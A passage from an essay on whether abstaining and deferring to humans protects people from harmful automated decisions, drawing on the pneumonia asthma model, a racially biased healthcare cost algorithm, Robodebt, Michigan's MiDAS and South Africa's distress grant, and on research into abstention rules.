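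The researchers could have fixed the asthma error by removing asthmatics from the training data, but they worried that nobody could read a network to see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

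The worry turned out to be reasonable. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an editable additive model on the same records and found the asthma pattern again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed.

This was a near miss, so nobody knows how many patients the networks would have harmed. The explanation is less certain than retellings suggest. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatics received intensive care, but in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls the doctors saying that asthmatics were "probably" admitted at once. Asthmatics may also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Either way, the records do not show how asthmatics fare without prompt treatment.

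Caruana adds that the same model could be right for another purpose. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside needs to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, and the asthma rule improves that forecast. The model would be just as confident about an asthmatic patient in the emergency department, where acting on its prediction could be fatal.

### The same case with invented numbers

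In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 asthmatics and 9,000 other patients come to a hospital with pneumonia. The death rate for asthmatics is 5 per cent under intensive care and 25 per cent if the hospital sends them home. For simplicity, the death rate for the other patients is 11 per cent both at home and on a ward.

The model has learned from records in which every asthmatic received intensive care. Its confidence in survival is therefore 95 per cent for asthmatics and 89 per cent for everyone else, and it is perfectly calibrated on those records. The system sends a patient home if that confidence is at least 90 per cent, and otherwise refers the case to a doctor for review.

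The learned rule sends all 1,000 asthmatics home, where 250 of them die instead of 50. It refers the other 9,000 patients for review, so the doctors spend their time on patients for whom the choice makes no difference and never see the asthmatics, for whom it matters most.

| Threshold | Patients sent home automatically | Selective risk on past records | Extra deaths | Extra deaths per 100 automatic decisions |
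|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10,000 | 10.4% | 200 | 2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5% | 200 | 20 |
| 96% | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

Raising the threshold from 85 to 90 per cent halves the selective risk but makes the average automatic decision ten times as harmful. The number of extra deaths stays the same, because the system would not have harmed any of the patients it stops deciding on. The hospital can prevent the deaths by setting the threshold above 95 per cent, but the system then makes no automatic decisions.

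### More data makes the wrong rule more certain

Abstention offers some protection while data are scarce. If the hospital has records of only 100 asthmatics, 5 of whom died, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their death rate reaches about 11 per cent. A system that sends patients home only when the whole interval is below 10 per cent would abstain. With 10,000 asthmatics and 500 deaths, the interval reaches only about 5.4 per cent, so the same system would send them home.

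The extra records remove the uncertainty due to limited knowledge, but they all describe asthmatics in intensive care. They make the estimate of the death rate there more precise but contain nothing about the death rate at home. A guarantee such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's has the same limitation. As labelled cases accumulate, the upper bound on selective risk falls towards 5 per cent, so the hospital gets a firmer guarantee for a policy that kills one asthmatic in five who would otherwise have lived.

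The real project had plenty of data of this kind. Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of 100 to 6,000 patients and saw little improvement beyond about 3,000, less than a third of the patients they had. They lacked data on similar patients treated at home. Only a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have supplied it cleanly, and they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would have gone without hospital care.

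The 2005 follow-up used better records. Its 2,287 patients included people treated outside hospital, and its target covered death, severe complications, and admissions to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthmatic who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would now count as having a bad outcome instead of simply as a survivor. Cooper and colleagues gave a different reason for the change. They said doctors probably consider more than the risk of death when they decide where to treat someone. These data still have a gap, because doctors chose who went home and presumably hospitalized the asthmatics who worried them.

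### Healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs

The pneumonia models predicted an outcome that everyone cared about, but in the healthcare case mentioned earlier, the developers wanted to find patients with serious needs and instead predicted their costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such commercial algorithm, which US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

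Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but these researchers had its inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same costs and health.

Black and White patients with similar scores had nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated for its target, cost, in both groups. It did not use race as a feature.

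Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

Both findings hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of costs will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, and making it more accurate will not correct this.

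The hospital's procedure already resembled deferral. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their own doctors, who were given more information and decided whether to enrol them. It did not prompt anyone to consider patients below the 55th percentile, a group that could easily include sick people with low costs.

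Moving the cut-offs would not have removed the bias. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above a cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group at every cut-off above the median, including from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent at the 97th percentile.

Review by doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2 per cent. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

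The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the patients each model ranked in its top 3 per cent.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
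| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, so ordinary measures of accuracy would not have revealed a problem with any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

This evidence is stronger than the pneumonia evidence because the algorithm was in use and the researchers measured its effect on who qualified for help. They did not measure how much better the excluded patients would have done in the programme. Like the health systems, they assumed that the people with the greatest needs would benefit most.

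### When the harm makes the prediction come true

An institution may notice a harmful rule soon after adopting it if the predictions start to fail. This would happen in the invented pneumonia example, where the model expects 5 per cent of asthmatics to die and 25 per cent do. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, call this a self-defeating prophecy and observe that the failure would at least alert the doctors that something was wrong, although patients would have died by then.

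Some harmful rules make their own predictions more accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so these patients lose a treatment that helped them, and their earlier deaths match the prediction.

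Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20 per cent survive that long without it. The model predicts that such a patient will die within six months. This is right for 60 per cent of the patients in the old records, who received radiotherapy. Once the hospital acts on the prediction and withholds radiotherapy, more of these patients die, so the prediction is right 80 per cent of the time and the model's error rate for this group halves.

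Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a hospital that used to treat everyone. If the treatment helps both groups of patients and the hospital now reserves it for the group with the better prognosis, the other group does worse, yet the model's AUC stays the same or rises. The proof does not cover the more complicated histories of real hospitals, but it does show that good accuracy after deployment is no evidence that a model is safe.

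They prove a similar result about calibration. If a model is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated after the hospital starts to act on it, then outcomes in each group are the same as before. Either the hospital hasn't changed how it treats the group, or the change hasn't affected outcomes. A useful warning of high risk should lead to treatment that lowers the risk, which will make the warning look too pessimistic. A hospital that judges its model only by calibration could therefore withdraw one that saves lives.

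Zezulka and Genin describe a similar danger in employment services. In Swiss administrative data, they found that workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, though they stood to gain the most. If an office uses risk predictions to withhold training from these workers as hopeless cases, many of them will stay unemployed, and the predictions will look correct in the office's records.

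### Would better uncertainty estimates catch these rules?

Defenders of abstention can reply that these are ordinary modelling mistakes, since one team had unsuitable data and another chose a poor label. They can add that a system with better uncertainty estimates would have assigned lower confidence to its predictions.

They were modelling mistakes, and at least one was largely fixable. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer of the cost algorithm, the manufacturer repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, features and training process, so the improvement came from the new label and not from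 better uncertainty estimates.

It is also unclear what a better estimate would have revealed. Given the invented pneumonia records, even Franc and Paplham's ideal predictor would put an asthmatic's chance of survival at 95 per cent and report no uncertainty from limited knowledge. A check for unfamiliar cases would not help either, since the records contain many asthmatics and the next one looks just like them. This problem is separate from confident errors on subgroups, because the model here gets the labels right and a better estimate would only bring it closer to them.

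A more careful version of the reply does work for pneumonia. The records contain no asthmatics whom doctors sent home, so a system that had to predict their survival at home would have no relevant data and should abstain. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind, which predict the outcome under a particular treatment. Zezulka and Genin likewise argue that anyone using predictions to allocate help should predict what would happen to a person under each available option.

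A model trained on whether patients died in hospital has a confidence score only for that outcome. The score does not show that the hospital is about to use the model to predict survival at home, so somebody has to notice the difference before the team can correct it. A team that then replaces the model with one that predicts survival at home has changed the target, as critics of abstention say it should.

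Even this version of the reply fails for healthcare costs. A system can be uncertain about what a patient will cost next year, but billing records alone cannot show whether cost is a fair measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues could test that only because they also had the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results.

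## Rules written by people and applied without any measure of doubt

The pneumonia models and the healthcare algorithm produced scores, so a hospital could set a threshold on them. The learned models that Dutch cities and the UK have used to rate people for welfare fraud also produced scores. Many public bodies instead use programs that apply rules written by officials, and these programs produce no score. In terms of Chow's rule, such a program behaves as if its probability of being right were 1 in every case. No threshold can make it abstain, so its coverage is 100 per cent.

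*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a program that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-paid caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Anyone reading the file with the purpose of the assessment in mind would have seen that the answer was absurd, but the program could only use it as recorded.

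Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a policy into code, or fill gaps in a vague policy with their own judgement. Australia's Robodebt scheme had some faults of this kind, but its main defect was that officials had designed an unlawful policy, which the software applied as intended.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that ran from 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of social security. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The law blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reproduces the commission's overview of how the scheme worked.

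1. The Department of Human Services compared the income that a person's employer had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to the department.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period. The period was often the entire financial year, or 26 fortnights.
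4. If the averaged income in a fortnight was above the amount a person could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.
5. The department raised a debt, to which it could add a 10 per cent penalty. It recovered the money through deductions from current benefits, repayment plans, debt collectors and tax refunds.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Dividing this by 26 gives A$1,000 for each fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing.

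The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would then reduce it by A$400. The table compares this honest claimant with someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid those earnings while on benefits.

| | Honest claimant | Claimant who hid earnings |
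|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, first half of the year | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, second half of the year | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Annual income reported by the employer | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefits received in the second half | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Benefits actually due | A$6,500 | A$1,300 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

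With the penalty, the honest claimant would owe A$5,720. The division and the annual total are both correct, but the total cannot be used to tell these two people apart. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out in The Conversation that earnings are unlikely to be steady for the many people who do not work standard full-time hours. Averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

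The department had compared tax records with declared income for years before Robodebt. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details of individual payments. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. In effect, the old process deferred every doubtful case to a person. Under Robodebt, the same mismatch was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

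The debts were often hard to disprove. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Letters went to old addresses, and staff deliberately left off the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaged income. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online scheme.

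The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people receive help when they have little or no income. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an administrative tribunal then rejected averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019.

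The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission found that it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The Australian Government's response lists 220,439 reviews before that point and 928,751 in the later phases, so about four-fifths came after the department should have stopped.

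In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Lawyers for the victims appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the commission reported. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment is about A$3,800. The administrator expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and, from mid-2028, to pay people who chose an individual assessment.

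The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The commission instead put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, according to *Robodebt*, a policy page from the Australian Greens political party. The second settlement adds as much as A$548.5 million to that cost.

### Michigan's fraud findings

An overpayment can be an honest mistake, but fraud requires intent, which is harder to establish from records. Michigan nevertheless let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), determine both whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17 (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

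The state was short of money when it adopted the system. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

A review made public in December 2016 found that 93 per cent of the computer's fraud accusations were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. That is a very high error rate for a program that could impose penalties without anyone checking its findings. The figure covers only accusations, so it doesn't measure how much real fraud the system missed.

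Accused people also had trouble finding out what they were supposed to have done. The state's auditor general concluded in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain the accusations better. By then the agency had promised that employees would double-check the system's findings, starting in autumn 2015. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, told Michigan Public (2016) that fully automating fraud findings had violated federal law, and called for the state to re-examine all the findings.

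The people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement. The agency's director, Dale (2023), acknowledged the 93 per cent error rate in a letter to the auditor general and wrote that work on a US$78 million replacement had begun in 2022.

### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults left without support during the Covid-19 pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to people aged 18 to 59 whose income is no more than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications only online and verifies them automatically against government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs. It also checks how much money has entered the applicant's bank account that month, and refuses the grant if the deposits exceed R624.

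The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) declared both kinds of automated check unconstitutional and invalid.

The bank check treated every deposit as income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that a deposit may be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf. The judge held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. The judge also noted that some applicants share an account with relatives or have no account at all, and that SASSA's own reports called the check a blunt instrument.

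Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The government argued that applicants should keep their records up to date. The judge called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government. When a database and a bank gave conflicting answers, the bank's answer prevailed, and the judge found no sound basis for this. Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so someone who had failed to explain a deposit in the application could not do so later. The government conceded that this appeal process was too narrow.

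The judge agreed with the government that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, and he found nothing wrong with asking applicants how they supported themselves. But he concluded that officials were using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. More than 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, while the government had budgeted for 10.5 million.

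The number of eligible people the checks exclude is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 study that found unemployment data to be more than a year out of date and estimated that the system wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million people. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants later told that court that the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion was 33 per cent and that 99 per cent of appeals against rejection fail. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but the government's lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people.

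The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers argued that automation was the only practical way to process applications from about 15 million people, and that human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had put its plans for a permanent replacement on hold until the ruling.

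### What abstention could have caught

A coded rule can abstain if its designers specify when it should. In Robodebt, an obvious condition for abstaining was the absence of the fortnightly earnings that the law required. In the example above, the annual total of A$26,000 is compatible with any debt from zero to A$6,500, depending on when the person earned the money. The designers could have made the program refer every case in which an annual total was the only evidence of income. That would have held all 99,404 of the averaged debts raised by January 2017 until an officer had looked for payslips.

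Such a condition would have been expensive. The department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken officers about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. The projected savings depended on removing staff from the process, so the department had a financial reason not to let the system abstain. Chow's rule would not have corrected this by itself, because it uses whatever costs the institution chooses, and an agency that counts a false debt as recovered money will see no reason to pay for a review.

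Even a small trial would have exposed the problem in Michigan. If staff had investigated 20 of the computer's fraud findings before sending any notices, they would have found about 19 false accusations on average. The agency could then have used the rule's overall error rate as a crude substitute for a confidence score on each case. Without scores to rank the findings, it could not have issued the most reliable ones and withheld the rest, so it would have had to refer every finding to a person.

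South Africa's system could have abstained when its sources conflicted. If an unemployed woman received R700 from a neighbour to buy groceries for the neighbour's family, her bank would show R700 while the government databases showed no income, and the system could send her application to an official. However, the same rule would miss a man who receives a one-off gift of R700 and whose old job still appears in the unemployment database, because both sources would wrongly indicate that he has an income. The government's point about scale also has some merit, because if one in ten of the 15 million people on the system had conflicting records, officials would have 1.5 million cases to resolve every month.

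Referral also does little good if the official has to apply the same rule as the computer. An official who must count every deposit as income will also refuse the woman with the R700. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when a person did not respond. A trial like the one imagined for Michigan has the same weakness. It works if the reviewers ask whether someone really committed fraud, but reviewers who accepted averaging as proof would have found few errors in Robodebt's debts.

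Questions such as whether averaging can prove a debt, or whether a gift is income, are about the rule and have the same answer for every claimant. The lawyers who raised the problem with averaging in 2014 found it by reading the Act, before the department had sent any letters. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms behind its automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

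## The reply that systems should abstain on more grounds than low confidence

Designers can make a system abstain based on anything they know about a case, not just the system's confidence. A defender of abstention can therefore accept that a confidence threshold misses harmful rules and propose other grounds for abstaining. Researchers have suggested abstaining when a mistake would do too much harm, when equally good models disagree, when the records rule out every answer, or when a prediction looks discriminatory.

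The earlier housing rule is a good test. With a confidence of 0.97, the model refuses the man who started work three weeks ago, because people in new jobs often miss the inspectors' morning appointment.

Decisions can be arbitrary because they are inconsistent or because they lack a good reason. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes this distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Inconsistent decisions treat similar people differently and make it hard to plan around the rules. Decisions without a good reason fail to respect the people they affect, even when an institution applies them consistently. US law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their rules, but private companies have no general duty of this kind.

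Automation mostly addresses inconsistency, because a program applies the same rule every time. The housing rule is arbitrary in the second sense. It treats everyone new to a job alike, but in effect it selects people who can attend a morning appointment, which has nothing to do with who is entitled to support.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that an institution should not presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before the institution harms someone, it must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and it must take more care when the harm would be worse. If the risk of harm is high, it should presume that the person is an exception until it is sufficiently confident otherwise.

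They draw on US criminal law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a death sentence could not follow automatically from the crime. The sentencing court first had to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. In 2012 the Supreme Court extended this principle to life without parole for juveniles.

Cen and Raghavan describe four ways in which exceptions arise:

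- **Sampling bias:** a medical condition appears only once in the training data, so the model does badly on patients who have it.
- **Limited model capacity:** the model is too simple for the pattern, as when it fits a straight line to a curve.
- **Distribution shift:** a model trained on criminal cases in the United States meets cases in the United Kingdom.
- **Partial observability:** a computer science department looks only at applicants' majors and grades, so it misses good applicants who studied something else but have relevant work experience.

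An institution has to weigh three factors. The first is individualization, or how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. More information usually helps, but it can also leave fewer comparable cases. If a model compares patients by their height and weight in every year of their lives, few will be similar to the current patient.

The second factor is uncertainty, some of which remains however much information the model has. The third is harm, which determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. In their extreme example, an institution must decide whether to confine a newborn for life based on a prediction that the child will commit murder, and no amount of information available at birth could justify the confinement.

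The proposal also shifts the burden of proof to the institution, which would have to justify its use of a score before applying it. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. Loomis objected that the score used gender, and the state's supreme court replied that gender made it more accurate. Cen and Raghavan answer that accuracy is an average and could not show that the score was suitable for Loomis.

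In the housing case, the result depends on how the office applies the right. The man is not an exception in any of the four ways, because the model correctly predicts that he would fail the check. If the office only weighs harm against uncertainty, it is using Chow's rule with a high loss for wrongful denials. With the earlier losses of 20 for a wrongful denial and 1 for a review, the expected loss from refusing him is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from a review, so the system refuses. His claim would go to a caseworker only if the office treated a wrongful denial as more than 33 times as bad as a review.

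A stricter version would protect him. The office could decide that losing housing support is so serious that no claim should be refused without a caseworker's judgement. It would not need to know about the missed appointments, because the harm of a refusal is obvious.

Other harmful rules lead to actions that look safe. The asthma rule would have sent patients home as low-risk, and the healthcare algorithm only allocated extra help, so nobody had an obvious reason to treat either result as an injury. Cen and Raghavan do not cover how to measure harm and refer readers to the GDPR's test of significant effects and the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. A hospital can use such categories to identify admissions as a sensitive field, but not to determine which patients would be in danger at home, so a harm-based trigger works only if someone has already identified the harm.

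Cen and Raghavan would also let people contest decisions afterwards, in three stages modelled on US employment discrimination law. A claimant first shows that the institution neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The institution can reply that doing better would take significant resources or disproportionately harm others, and the claimant can then propose a workable alternative. This process could reveal the flaw in the housing rule, since the man could explain that he was at work when the inspector called. But he would already have lost his benefit, and someone would still have to recognise that his explanation applied to other claimants.

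### Abstaining when models disagree

Training a model on a slightly different sample of old files may change its answer for the same person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, show this with COMPAS records, which researchers use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. (A. Feder Cooper is not the Cooper of the pneumonia studies.) They trained 100 models in the same way on different samples of the records. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. If a court used just one of these models, the second defendant's prediction would depend on which model the court used.

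They call the amount of agreement self-consistency and define it as the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same answer. To estimate it, they repeatedly draw records at random from the training set, with replacement, and train a model on each sample. If *B*₀ of the *B* models answer no and *B*₁ answer yes, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

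This is the share of all pairs of models that agree. Ten models form 45 pairs, which gives these results with a threshold of 0.75:

| Split among ten models | Pairs that agree | Self-consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 20 | 0.44 | Abstain |
| 8 to 2 | 29 | 0.64 | Abstain |
| 9 to 1 | 36 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 10 to 0 | 45 | 1.00 | Answer |

When self-consistency reaches the threshold, the system gives the majority's answer. Cooper, Lee and colleagues usually trained 101 models. With that many models, a threshold of 0.75 means the system answers only when at most 14 models' answers differ from the majority's.

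With random forests, which are models built from many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS records had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were at about 0.5, so the predictions for them were close to coin flips. A threshold of 0.75 would have meant abstaining on almost half of the cases.

Disagreement among the models was a good sign of error. On Old Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, single random forests were wrong 17 per cent of the time on average. With abstention, the error rate was 8 per cent on the cases the system answered and would have been close to 40 per cent on the rest. In a second version, each voter was an average of many models, which made the voters agree more often. This version abstained less but was wrong on 14 per cent of the cases it answered.

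Self-consistency also changed what the researchers could conclude about fairness. Individual models had very different error rates for different groups, so a study that tested only a few models could find a large gap by chance. On most datasets, the gaps nearly disappeared once Cooper, Lee and colleagues accounted for variation between models. But they measured the gaps against the recorded labels, so the result does not show that the labels were fair.

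This method deals with arbitrariness in the first sense. A single program is consistent from one case to the next, but the choice of program can be a matter of luck. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, points out that decisions are hard to justify if they depend on which of several equally defensible models an institution deploys. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects this problem to legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process.

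But the method does not help the man in the new job. If the office trains 101 models on different samples of its files, nearly every sample will contain many newcomers who missed their appointments. All 101 models will refuse him, giving a self-consistency of 1. Cooper, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Their method varies which records a model learns from, but not how the records were collected or how the target was chosen.

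An office could extend the idea by training models on different targets. In the healthcare study, a model that predicted costs and one that predicted chronic conditions selected noticeably different patients. A system could abstain on patients whom one model ranks high and the other ranks low. This would flag some sick patients with low costs, but only if someone had already doubted the cost target and found another to compare it with.

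### Abstaining when the records rule out both answers

O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, compare answers directly with the records. They group people who have exactly the same features and require one answer for each group, because they consider it unfair to treat identical people differently. If 50 of a group's 100 members have the outcome, either answer would be wrong for half the group. The system should then abstain because there is enough evidence to show that neither answer fits.

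The method tests each answer by asking what a new group of the same size would probably look like. If *T* of *N* people had the outcome, and every true rate was equally plausible beforehand, then the true rate *p* now has the distribution

*p* ~ Beta(*T* + 1, *N* − *T* + 1).

This is a curve that peaks at *T*/*N* and narrows as the group grows. The system can use it to calculate how likely each possible count is in a new group. Answering "no" for everyone corresponds to a count of zero, and answering "yes" to a count of *N*. The system rejects an answer if its count is too unlikely, and abstains if it rejects both.

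If 3 of 6 cases in a group are positive, there is about a 5 per cent chance that a new group of six would have none. Both answers therefore remain possible, and the system chooses between them using larger groups that share some of the same features. If 51 of 100 cases are positive, a count of zero or 100 is practically impossible, so the system abstains. One such group in the COMPAS data was 126 non-white men with the same age range, charge and range of prior offences. Of these men, 45 per cent reoffended within two years, yet all three standard models in the comparison predicted that none would.

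Using the larger groups can also correct a pattern of errors. One group in the income data contained 103 non-white married women in office jobs, 34 of whom had high incomes. A decision tree and a neural network predicted a high income for none of them. O'Neill and Costello's system predicted it for 10, which was still too few but within the range consistent with the evidence.

The price is a large number of abstentions on some datasets.

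| Dataset | Share of people in groups where the system abstains | Accuracy on the rest | Best accuracy of the three standard models on the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 50.4% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 9.6% | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| Bank Marketing (product uptake) | 11.3% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The accuracy figures overstate the new system's performance because it used every record, including those on which the researchers measured its accuracy, while the other models learned from only 80 per cent. This matters most for COMPAS, where 5,388 people fall into 1,485 groups, an average of fewer than four per group. A system that uses the outcomes in such small groups can partly memorise them. O'Neill and Costello leave a test on new cases to future work.

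This trigger can catch the housing rule, though for an unrelated reason. Suppose that 1,000 past claimants had the same features as the man and 30 of them passed the check. The chance that a new group of 1,000 would contain no passes is about 4 in 10 billion. That is far below the cut-off of 1 in 20 million that O'Neill and Costello used for the income data, so the system would reject "refuse everyone". It would also reject "pay everyone", so it would send the man's claim to a caseworker. With only 100 such claimants and 3 passes, the chance of no passes would be about 6 per cent, and the system would refuse him.

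More records can therefore make this system abstain more, whereas they made a confidence rule abstain less. In a large group, the chance of seeing no exceptions roughly halves with each exception on record. At this cut-off, about two dozen exceptions would make the system abstain, even if they were a tiny share of the group. The office would therefore have to review many large groups for which its rule was reasonable.

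The protection also depends on the records containing exceptions. If no newcomer had passed the check, the system would refuse the man however many files the office had, and nothing in the records would indicate that the check itself was at fault. O'Neill and Costello say that drawing fair conclusions from unfair data remains an open problem. Their method allows the office to start from a different assumption about the true rate, but someone would have to know which groups the records were unfair to.

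### Abstaining when a prediction looks unfair

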